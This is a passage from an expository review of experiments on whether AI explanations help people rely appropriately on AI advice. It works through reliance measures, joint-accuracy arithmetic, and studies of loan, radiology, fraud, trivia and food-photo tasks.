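relative self-reliance = (initially right answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice) ÷ (all initially right answers that receive wrong advice)

A perfect score on both would mean that the person accepted all the correct advice and rejected all the incorrect advice.

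Suppose a loan officer and the bank's system disagree on 30 applications. The system is right on 20 and the officer on 10. The officer reviews these applications without explanations, then reviews 30 similar ones with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
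| Correct final decisions | 18 of 30 (60%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

With explanations, the officer followed 90% of the right advice, up from 70%, and 80% of the wrong advice, up from 60%. Total accuracy improved because the officer followed the system more often and the system was right in most of the disagreements. But the officer became half as likely to resist bad advice, and no better at telling it from good advice.

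The same behaviour would do harm if the system were less accurate. If it were right on only 10 of the 30 applications, explanations would reduce the number of correct decisions from 15 to 13. Even when the system is usually right, the extra reliance can lose the bank money if a wrongly approved loan loses far more than a wrongly refused one.

Real experiments have found similar patterns. When Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, explanations affected how often people accepted right advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice, according to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023).

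*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off much like the loan officer's. People who saw explanations with similar examples corrected more of their wrong answers than people who saw only which features mattered, but they kept fewer of their right answers than people who had no explanation. The sizes of both effects were uncertain, with intervals of about 0% to 33% for the first and 1% to 25% for the second.

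In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which is not a clear difference. According to the paper, the overall gain should not be treated as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

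The two ratios have limitations. If a system is right 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, then only 7 of every 100 cases count towards relative self-reliance, compared with 27 for relative AI reliance. A small study may therefore provide very little evidence about resistance to bad advice. Given Swaroop and colleagues' finding about advice shown first under time pressure, a test in which people always decide before seeing the advice may also underestimate overreliance in workplaces where the advice appears immediately.

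### What reliance studies leave out

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. Ten measured relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance.

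Ten of the studies took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. This view treats a person who corrects a wrong answer after getting correct advice the same as one who was right from the start, even though only the first needed the advice. It therefore can't show whether the advice changed a person's decision.

The review included only studies that measured appropriate reliance, so it can't show how many others still measure only trust. One recent example is the caption experiment by Truss and colleagues, which didn't measure reliance or whether people could find errors. They recommend adding both measures, especially where the stakes are high.

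Even the selected studies don't closely match real use. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Most covered a single session, although people may change how much they rely on a system as they see it succeed and fail. Nearly all the measures are also designed for advice that is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects, so they don't apply when a loan officer asks a language model to draft a letter, keeps two paragraphs and rewrites the rest.

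### The case for asking people

Stated trust still matters because it may affect whether people use a system at all. Reliance experiments can't show whether participants would have chosen to look at the advice, because it is already on the screen. A doctor who distrusts a diagnostic tool may never open it, and so never see its explanations. Gao and colleagues cite research in which distrust of an AI's answers was the most common reason for asking a person instead. If people avoid a good system because they underestimate it, an explanation that raises their trust is useful.

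Stated trust is also somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on the system followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. This moderate correlation leaves about 82% of the variation in following advice unexplained. The participants had already received the advice, so the result supports the argument about adoption only indirectly.

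The same experiment suggests that a low rating is not necessarily a failure. People who made more use of the AI's explanations reported slightly more reliance on the system, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported less. Some low ratings may therefore come from people who check the evidence.

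## Do people decide better when the AI explains its advice?

Appropriate reliance matters mainly because it should lead to better decisions. When an AI advises and a person decides, the accuracy of the final decisions depends on how often the advice is right and on what the person does with it. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *p* is the person's accuracy when the advice is right, and *q* is their accuracy when the advice is wrong, then:

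joint accuracy = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

An experiment on tutoring provides figures for all three. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". A language model advised the participants, and the researchers arranged the cases so that its advice was right 80% of the time. The table shows the results for the people recruited online.

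| | Accuracy when the AI was right (*p*) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (*q*) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.7% | 46.4% | 71% |
| AI's verdict | 86.6% | 24.5% | 74% |
| AI's verdict with written reasons | 88.5% | 20.3% | 75% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 80% |

In the second row, for instance, 0.8 × 86.6% + 0.2 × 24.5% is 74%. The AI's verdict improved people's judgements when it was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and the written reasons strengthened both effects. Because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, a one-point rise in *p* offsets a four-point fall in *q*. Explanations can therefore raise joint accuracy while increasing overreliance, as in the loan officer's case.

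A person who always follows the advice matches the AI's accuracy, *a*, which here is 80%. To beat the AI, a person has to gain more by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice. When the advice came with written reasons, people lost 9.2 points by rejecting right advice and gained only 4.1 by rejecting wrong advice, so they ended up about five points below the AI.

### Why a study needs three baselines

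*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines complementary performance as a person and an AI doing better together than either does alone. To find out whether explanations contribute to it, researchers have to compare people who receive explained advice with people working alone, the AI working alone, and people who receive the same advice without explanations.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
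|---|---|
| The person alone | The combined effect of the advice and the explanation |
| The AI alone | Whether involving a person improves on the AI |
| The person with unexplained advice | The effect of the explanation itself |

In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly by themselves, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Comparing explained advice only with people working alone would be misleading, because it would show an 11.8-point gain even though the whole gain came before anyone saw an explanation. The AI's past accuracy was about 76%, so it would probably have done far better alone, yet the participants became more confident.

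Bansal and colleagues compared figures from seven earlier studies in which explained advice had improved people's decisions. In all seven, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study, people who had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0%. Such a team can still be worth having if the law or the stakes require a person to decide. In that case, the most useful baseline is how well people decide with unexplained advice.

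### Trivia players with a computer partner

Feng and Boyd-Graber used a trivia game called Quizbowl. Each question appears one word at a time, with obscure clues first and easy ones last. Players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer, gaining ten points if they are right and losing five if they are wrong. In the study, a computer partner updated its guesses every four words, and the player decided whether to use them.

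Besides the highlighted key words and the supporting passages, the computer could show its top ten guesses with a score for each. The researchers could switch each of the three aids on or off, which gave eight combinations. The analysis covered 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. It used a regression to separate the effects of the aids from those of the player's skill and the question's difficulty.

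Highlights helped experts most, while the supporting passages helped novices most. Experts gained more from having both, but novices did not, perhaps because they had too much to read. Novices interrupted much later than experts when neither group had aids and at about the same point when both did, although they were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the novices trusted the computer too much, whereas the experts knew enough to ignore its bad guesses. The two groups also played under different conditions, since the experts competed with one another and the novices had no opponents.

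Two questions show how the passages could help or mislead. One asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. The passage said that Thoreau had done so, and the three experts who saw it answered correctly before the question was half over. Nobody without the passage answered correctly before 72% of the question had appeared. On another question, the computer correctly guessed Copernicus, but its passage said that the preface to his book was "not actually by him". Three experts rejected the right answer, apparently because the "not" misled them.

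The study included people playing without aids and people who saw only the computer's guesses, but it did not report the computer's own accuracy on the 160 questions. As a result, other researchers have interpreted it in opposite ways. Bansal and colleagues list it as a case in which the AI was better than the players, because the system had defeated top trivia players. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, list it as a case of complementary performance, even though both had also worked on Bansal's paper. Without the computer's score, nobody can tell which interpretation is right.

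### When the person and the AI are equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had left little room for complementary performance. If an AI is much more accurate than the person it advises, most of its mistakes may be ones the person would make too. So they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

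Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions. In every version of the experiment, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so in the formula *p* rose and *q* fell, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

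A beer review from the study suggests how this happens. The review opened with praise and ended with criticism, but the AI highlighted the praise, so a reader could easily stop there and miss the criticism. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both verdicts made people somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice. The researchers then tried an adaptive version, which showed the case for the other answer only when the AI was unsure, but it did not significantly improve accuracy either.

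*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from a later experiment with explanations written by a language model. The explanations increased reliance on the AI mostly when it was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The most encouraging results come from people doing their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to find defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards. All the workers saw a score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless), and about half also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. The accuracy figures in Truss and colleagues' caption come from this study.

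The researchers mainly measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of faultless boards that they approved. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% for workers with the score alone, 96.3% for workers with the heatmap, and 95.6% for the AI by itself. Workers with heatmaps followed 98.6% of the right advice, up from 93.5%, and overruled 96.9% of the wrong advice, up from 86.4%. They took about five seconds per picture with or without the heatmap.

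The evidence about wrong advice is limited. Judging by its published scores, the AI missed two of the 28 defective boards and wrongly flagged three of the 172 faultless ones, so the improvement in *q* rests on only five pictures. Senoner and colleagues also didn't tell workers how accurate the AI was. Some of those who saw only the score may have rejected good advice because they couldn't judge it, and telling them the AI's accuracy might have closed part of the gap.

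In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. The table shows the published results and two columns derived from them, one for the X-rays without lesions and one for accuracy over all 50.

| | X-rays with lesions identified | Clear X-rays identified | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 71.4% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 90% |
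| Radiologists with the score | 90.4% | 67.8% | 79.1% | 71% |
| Radiologists with the score and heatmap | 90.4% | 77.2% | 83.8% | 79% |

Heatmaps clearly helped the radiologists, but only by reducing false alarms. Whether the radiologists with heatmaps did better than the AI depends on the measure. Their balanced accuracy was slightly higher than the AI's, but their plain accuracy was much lower because they raised many more false alarms. They also found many more of the lesions, which could easily justify the false alarms if missing a lesion is much worse than doing an unnecessary scan.

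The heatmaps did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed 82.1% of the right advice, up from 72.4%, but overruled 50.8% of the wrong advice, down from 57.7%. The fall is again based on five images, so it may be due to chance. Neither experiment can establish complementary performance, because neither included people working without the AI, and the radiologists might have found just as many lesions unaided.

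### What the pooled results show

Three meta-analyses combine the results of many such experiments. They express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered nine articles. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments, with and without explanations. The newest, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covered 27 articles. The table gives each estimate with its 95% confidence interval.

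| Comparison | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI advice, against the person alone | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained advice, against unexplained advice | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | No significant difference | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Person with AI advice, against the better of the two alone | Not estimated | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | Not estimated |

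In the first row, the 2022 and 2026 figures are for explained advice, while the 2024 figure covers AI help of any kind. Together, the rows show that AI advice helps people considerably and that explaining it adds very little. They also show that, on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

An effect of 0.09 is small in practice. In the tutoring experiment, it would amount to less than one percentage point of accuracy. Even this may be too high, because Haag found an effect of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk.

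The effect varies somewhat around this average. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect of explanations in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. The most negative result in their sample came from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), which concluded that predictions tended to help people but that explaining them added no specific benefit. In Haag's larger sample, five unusual results accounted for most of the variation among 68 comparisons. This would make sense if explanations usually have little effect but have a large one in a few situations.

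Whether explanations help people decide better doesn't seem to depend on the type of explanation. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that show the important inputs, those that show similar examples, and those that describe what would change the output.

The relative skill of the person and the AI matters much more. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (an effect of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). They illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, both using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

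### Can the person check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person check whether the advice is correct. They call this check verification, a word Narayanan and colleagues used only for checking an output against the explanation.

Their main example is a maze. The question is whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers "yes" and highlights a path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can trace the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in mathematics also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Tracing the path can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because the maze may have another way out.

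Most explanations don't let people check the advice this way. If a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists age and past arrests as its main reasons, the list shows what the system used, but nobody can use it to confirm the prediction. People may find the reasons sensible and agree, or find them odd and explain them away. On this account, faithfulness hardly matters for the decision itself, because a path through the maze is just as useful if the AI found it differently from how the explanation suggests.

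To support the argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier results. In 21, the explanation didn't let the person check the AI's advice, and the person and the AI did not achieve complementary performance. In three, they achieved it with an explanation that didn't allow such a check, but also with no explanation at all. In the remaining five, which include Quizbowl and a maze experiment, the explanation let the person check the advice, and Fok and Weld count the performance as complementary.

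The perfect match is a reason for some caution, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known, and the Quizbowl result is uncertain. A stronger test would first measure how quickly and reliably each explanation lets people confirm right answers and reject wrong ones, and then use those measurements to predict which explanations would improve decisions.

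### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report the maze experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They explain the mixed results by how people choose among three options: accepting the advice without thinking, doing the task alone, or checking the advice, perhaps with the help of the explanation. In their account, people weigh the effort of each option against what they expect to gain.

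Suppose a wrong decision costs a loan officer $10 and the AI is wrong in one case out of ten. A perfect check then saves an average of $1 per case, so checking is worthwhile only if the officer's time and effort are worth less than that. If the AI is wrong in one case out of a hundred, the check saves an average of only 10 cents, and a sensible officer may stop checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments found no reduction in overreliance because the explanations used in them did not make checking any easier. Reading an explanation can take as long as doing the task. Their account is consistent with Fok and Weld's on easy mazes and short reviews, but they also predict that motivation matters. People may ignore an explanation that would have exposed a mistake if little depends on the answer, and may check even when checking is hard if the stakes are high.

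### How the accounts fit the experiments

Both accounts fit Bansal and colleagues' results well. Highlights in a beer review don't settle whether the review is positive, and they save little effort because the review is short. The factory heatmaps pointed to a suspect component, and workers could compare it with a picture of a faultless board beside it, so a glance could confirm that a part was missing. A heatmap on a chest X-ray also shows where to look, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion.

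Guessing someone's age from a photograph is even harder to check, because knowing that a model used the skin around the eyes doesn't tell anyone whether the person is 40 or 50. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, gave 1,058 people this task and included all three baselines. The average error was 10.0 years for people alone, 8.5 for the model alone, 8.4 for people who saw the model's guess and 8.0 for those who also saw a heatmap. The last difference was not statistically significant. Heatmaps placed at random, mostly on the background, gave an error of 8.7 years, which was not significantly different either.

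So the same type of explanation can let people check an answer in one task but not in another, which may be why Haag found no difference between types. The Quizbowl results fit this pattern less well. Highlights helped experts more than passages did, even though the passage about Thoreau let players check a guess and a highlighted word in the question doesn't show that a guess is right. But highlights were quicker to use because players didn't have to look away from the question, which favours the effort account.

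*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) tests the effort account more directly, using data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, then saw the AI's advice and made a final choice. This second step took less than five seconds in 44.8% of cases. It took about 46% less time when the AI agreed with the first choice than when it disagreed, as the effort account predicts. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people who received that explanation missed the instruction. However, that case was the easiest in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read the explanation closely.

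But getting people to read the explanation is not enough. In the tutoring experiment, people recruited online took an average of 6.9 seconds per case when they saw only the AI's verdict and 11.9 seconds when they also saw written reasons. They evidently spent time on the reasons, yet they followed wrong advice more often than people who saw only the verdict, and their accuracy did not significantly improve. The reasons supported the verdict but gave readers no way to test it. This result supports Fok and Weld, because if people followed wrong advice only out of laziness, those who took more time would be expected to catch more errors.

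The trained tutors took about as long as the people recruited online, but they rejected correct advice more often. With the AI's help, the tutors scored between 70% and 73%, while the online group scored between 74% and 77%. The two groups had been about equally accurate without help, so the tutors' professional experience seems to have made them more sceptical without making them better at this task. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding about skill therefore depends on how well people perform, which may not be clear from their job title.

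Evidence from medicine is less clear. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images with increasingly detailed help from an AI that was right about 81% of the time. When the AI reported low confidence, the clinicians agreed with it less and took longer. This fits the effort account, because checking is more worthwhile when the advice is more likely to be wrong. Marking the tumour's location did not significantly reduce mental demand, and it raised stress in one of the two versions tested. All the clinicians used the versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected these results.

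The paper also reports that high AI confidence slightly reduced accuracy, and attributes this to overreliance. The figures behind this claim appear to contain an error. The estimated fall in accuracy was 1.5 points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675), which would make the first estimate about thirty times as precise as the second. For trust, agreement and time, the two estimates are almost equally precise. Swapping either the two accuracy estimates or their p-values would make them about equally precise too. With the estimates swapped, high confidence would have reduced accuracy by 8.7 points, while with the p-values swapped, it would have had no significant effect.

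## Do explanation-only results predict results in use?

Studies of real decisions cost far more than explanation-only tasks. If the explanations that did best in explanation-only tasks also did best in real decisions, researchers could usually skip the more expensive studies. To test whether they do, an experimenter has to use the same explanations in both tasks and change as little else as possible.

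*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) came close to this design. In one experiment, people predicted an AI's answers, and in the other they answered the same questions themselves with the AI's help.

### The same plates of food, two questions

Participants in both experiments looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. The question each time was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered 18 of the 24 questions correctly and gave one of two kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, so that people could apply general rules such as "bacon is fatty". Everyone who saw explanations got one kind for 12 plates and the other kind for the rest.

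Both kinds of explanation, examples and ingredient lists, could expose the AI's mistakes. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could discover the error by comparing the plate with the examples. In another, the list included avocados and bacon, although the plate held apples and beets.

The prediction experiment had 183 participants, who learned each plate's true fat content and then predicted the AI's answer. The decision experiment had 102, who judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw only its answer, and 18 had no help.

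| | Examples | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Prediction task: AI's answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Both differences in trust were statistically significant, as was the 15-point gap when the AI was wrong. When asked to choose, 62% of people in the prediction task preferred the AI that gave examples, while 63% of those in the decision task preferred the one that gave rules.

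People in the decision task therefore trusted and preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching mistakes. Ratings from the prediction task favored the better explanation, but that may be luck, since the prediction scores gave no reason to choose either.

### How much the gap is worth

The joint accuracy formula shows what these figures mean for decisions overall. With an AI that is right 75% of the time:

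examples: 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% = 74.3%

rules: 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% = 72.8%

Compared with rules, examples gain 3.75 points on the questions the AI got wrong and lose 2.25 on those it got right, a net advantage of 1.5 points. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the two kinds of explanation. With either kind, accuracy is slightly below the 75% that people would have scored by accepting every answer. The choice would matter more with a less accurate AI. If the AI were right half the time and people behaved the same way, they would score 70.5% with examples and 64.5% with rules.

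Explanations of either kind improved decisions. People were right 74% of the time with them, 68% with the AI's answer alone and 46% with no AI, which is about what they would score by tossing a coin. The published results don't divide the 68% into cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so the six-point gain could come from catching more of the AI's mistakes or from following the AI more often.

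### Does a prediction task force people to pay attention?

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the contrast to effort. People avoid hard thinking when they can, but a prediction task directs them to study the explanation. Participants in that task preferred the examples, which they found slightly less demanding than the rules (2.79 against 2.94 out of 5). In the decision task, participants could accept the AI's answer without working through the ingredients. The researchers suspect that many did so, which would explain why they missed more mistakes with rules. The researchers add that a list that takes some thought may have made the AI seem more competent.

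A small follow-up study weakly supports this account. Eleven people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and nine said they trusted them more, which matches the prediction experiment even though these people were making decisions. Talking through each choice may have made them pay attention to explanations they would otherwise have skipped.

But the participants were mostly graduate students, so they may have differed from the online group in other ways. The researchers also noticed that these participants agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with examples, the opposite of the online result. Extra attention may have made people like the examples more, but it doesn't seem to have helped them use the examples to catch mistakes. Participants in the online decision experiment weren't asked how demanding the explanations were, so the main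 step in the argument is still a conjecture.

Participants could have done well on the prediction task without using the explanations. They knew the true fat content, and the AI was right on three plates out of four, so anyone who assumed that it was always right would have predicted 75% of its answers. People averaged only 64%. No group made predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either kind helped. A prediction task with the safeguards that Hase and Bansal used might have found a difference between the two kinds of explanation.

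The study covers one subject and a simulated AI, and the two experiments differed in small ways, including the pay and the exact wording of the explanations. The reversal is also clearer for trust than for performance, where there was a tie in one task and a difference in the other. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and found the same pattern of significant results.

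### An easy model to predict, and a hard one to correct

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave both tasks to the same people. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw a "clear" model, which showed the weight it gave to each fact, and others saw a "black box", which showed only its prices. The two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded prices for all the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation varied.

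In the first experiment, people guessed what price the model would give, saw its price, and then made their own estimate. The researchers calculated two distances:

simulation error = |model's price − person's guess of the model's price|

deviation = |model's price − person's own estimate|

As expected, the clear two-fact model was the easiest to predict. But people followed it no more closely than they followed the eight-fact black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were and following it would have helped. They reported slightly more confidence in the clear model, by a quarter of a point out of five, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

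One test apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so they priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw a clear model stayed closer to this inflated price than people who saw a black box. The model whose prices people could predict most easily was therefore among those they corrected least. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

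Predicting the model's price may even have contributed to the mistake. People who could work out that price would have written down a figure that was far too high, and might then have adjusted it too little. People with a black box often wrongly assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, so they started from a lower figure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suspected that the numbers in the clear display distracted people from the layout.

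Two further experiments help to separate these causes. In the third, people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and the disadvantage of the clear models disappeared. In the fourth, nobody had to predict the model's price, yet the disadvantage returned, so a bad starting figure can't be the whole cause. The disadvantage largely disappeared again when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, which supports the idea that people with a clear model had overlooked the layout.

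The prediction task did give one useful warning, about the clear eight-fact model. This model was the hardest to predict in the first two experiments, and people who used it also made the least accurate estimates. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, but it suggests that a very poor prediction score may be more informative than a very good one.

The researchers themselves designed the three-bathroom apartment using the visible weights, which showed that the model would overvalue bathrooms. The clear model's fault was therefore visible to people who had the time and a reason to look for it. The participants were laypeople working on one subject with one type of model, and real estate agents might well have noticed the problem with the bathrooms.

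### Scores that involve no people

Scoring explanations automatically takes even less effort. Three common scores for heatmaps measure how well the highlighted area overlaps a box a person drew around the object in the photograph. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether these scores predict how well people make decisions using the heatmaps. They asked 320 laypeople to judge whether an image classifier's labels were correct.

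The researchers correlated each heatmap's scores with people's accuracy, image by image. For one heatmap method on photographs of everyday objects and animals, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. In every other case they were close to zero, between −0.12 and 0.07. People often decided correctly even when the heatmap missed the object.

The comparison used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it can't show whether the scores predict how well people catch mistakes. This limit matters for safety. The scores also test plausibility, since they measure agreement with a person's idea of where the object is.

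### A more realistic study of fraud

The explanations in these experiments might have failed because the participants weren't doing their own jobs. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, studied professionals who review online purchases for fraud. An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues (2021) had used the same setting and credited explanations with a significant gain in accuracy. The new study brought back the same three analysts and made the task more like their normal work:

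- Fraud made up 15% of the cases, as it did in reality, instead of half.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as well as approve or decline it.
- Two control conditions showed randomly chosen features, or useless ones such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.
- The main measure was the money lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

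The researchers estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase cost the shop $300, while blocking an honest one cost it $80, including the chance of losing the customer. Each condition had 500 purchases.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Money lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Details and the model's risk score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
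| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Score and LIME explanation | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate. None of the three real explanations improved their decisions further, and two significantly slowed the analysts down. The choice of measure matters because LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and also the largest loss, although neither difference from the score alone was statistically significant.

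The analysts were nevertheless more confident with real explanations than with the score alone. They were less confident with the random and irrelevant explanations, so they could tell that these were worse, but their decisions were about as good as with real ones. As in the study with plates of food, people's opinions of the explanations poorly predicted how much the explanations helped them.

The new measure can't be the only reason for the changed conclusion, because explanations didn't improve plain accuracy either. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their study can't show which of the other changes mattered, or whether the earlier gain was partly luck. There were only three analysts, so the results may also reflect their personal habits. The analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the real explanations after the score, but practice should have made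 them faster, so the order doesn't explain the slowdown.

Two of the researchers discuss this study and another in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023). The other study was about matching scientific papers to suitable reviewers, and used a simplified task with stand-in participants. People who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores, though most of them believed the highlights helped. In one case the highlights missed a phrase about rising river levels, the detail that distinguished the right document from the others. People did better with a method that highlighted similar passages in the two documents without explaining how the model worked.

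### What the newest evidence adds

Later researchers have extended these comparisons more than they have repeated them. The closest successor to the fraud study is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026). Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases involving fraud, credit and other risks. The explanations were Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs according to how much each one adds. Calculating them requires replacing "missing" inputs with something, and the study compared eight ways of doing so.

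No version reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Three versions clearly raised confidence, increasing the odds of a higher rating by about half. The standard automatic scores didn't indicate which explanations people found clear. The version that replaced missing inputs with zeros had the best deletion score of the eight, which should make it one of the most faithful, but it was the least likely to be rated clear. Another version did best on the insertion test and concentrated on the fewest inputs, but people also found it confusing.

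Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign, but the study doesn't establish that people deferred more, because it doesn't show separately how often they followed wrong advice.

### The effect of what people already know

The theorems of Chen and colleagues also predict a difference between the two kinds of result, because finding a model's errors takes some knowledge of the task. The researchers tested the role of that knowledge with 242 people, who judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile showed an age, a level of education, a simulated model's answer, and a highlight on the feature that supposedly mattered most. For one group, the researchers hid what the features meant by calling them "A" and "B". That group had no means of questioning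 the model and agreed with it 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who could read the real names.

A second comparison used the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The researchers gave them pairs of cases in which the model's answer was the same but the highlight differed. Participants agreed with the model 90.7% of the time when the highlight fell on education and fitted their beliefs, and 83.6% of the time when it fell on age and made the answer look odd. Since the answers were identical, the explanation must have caused the difference. But the difference was small, and the experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show that people's beliefs led them to better decisions.

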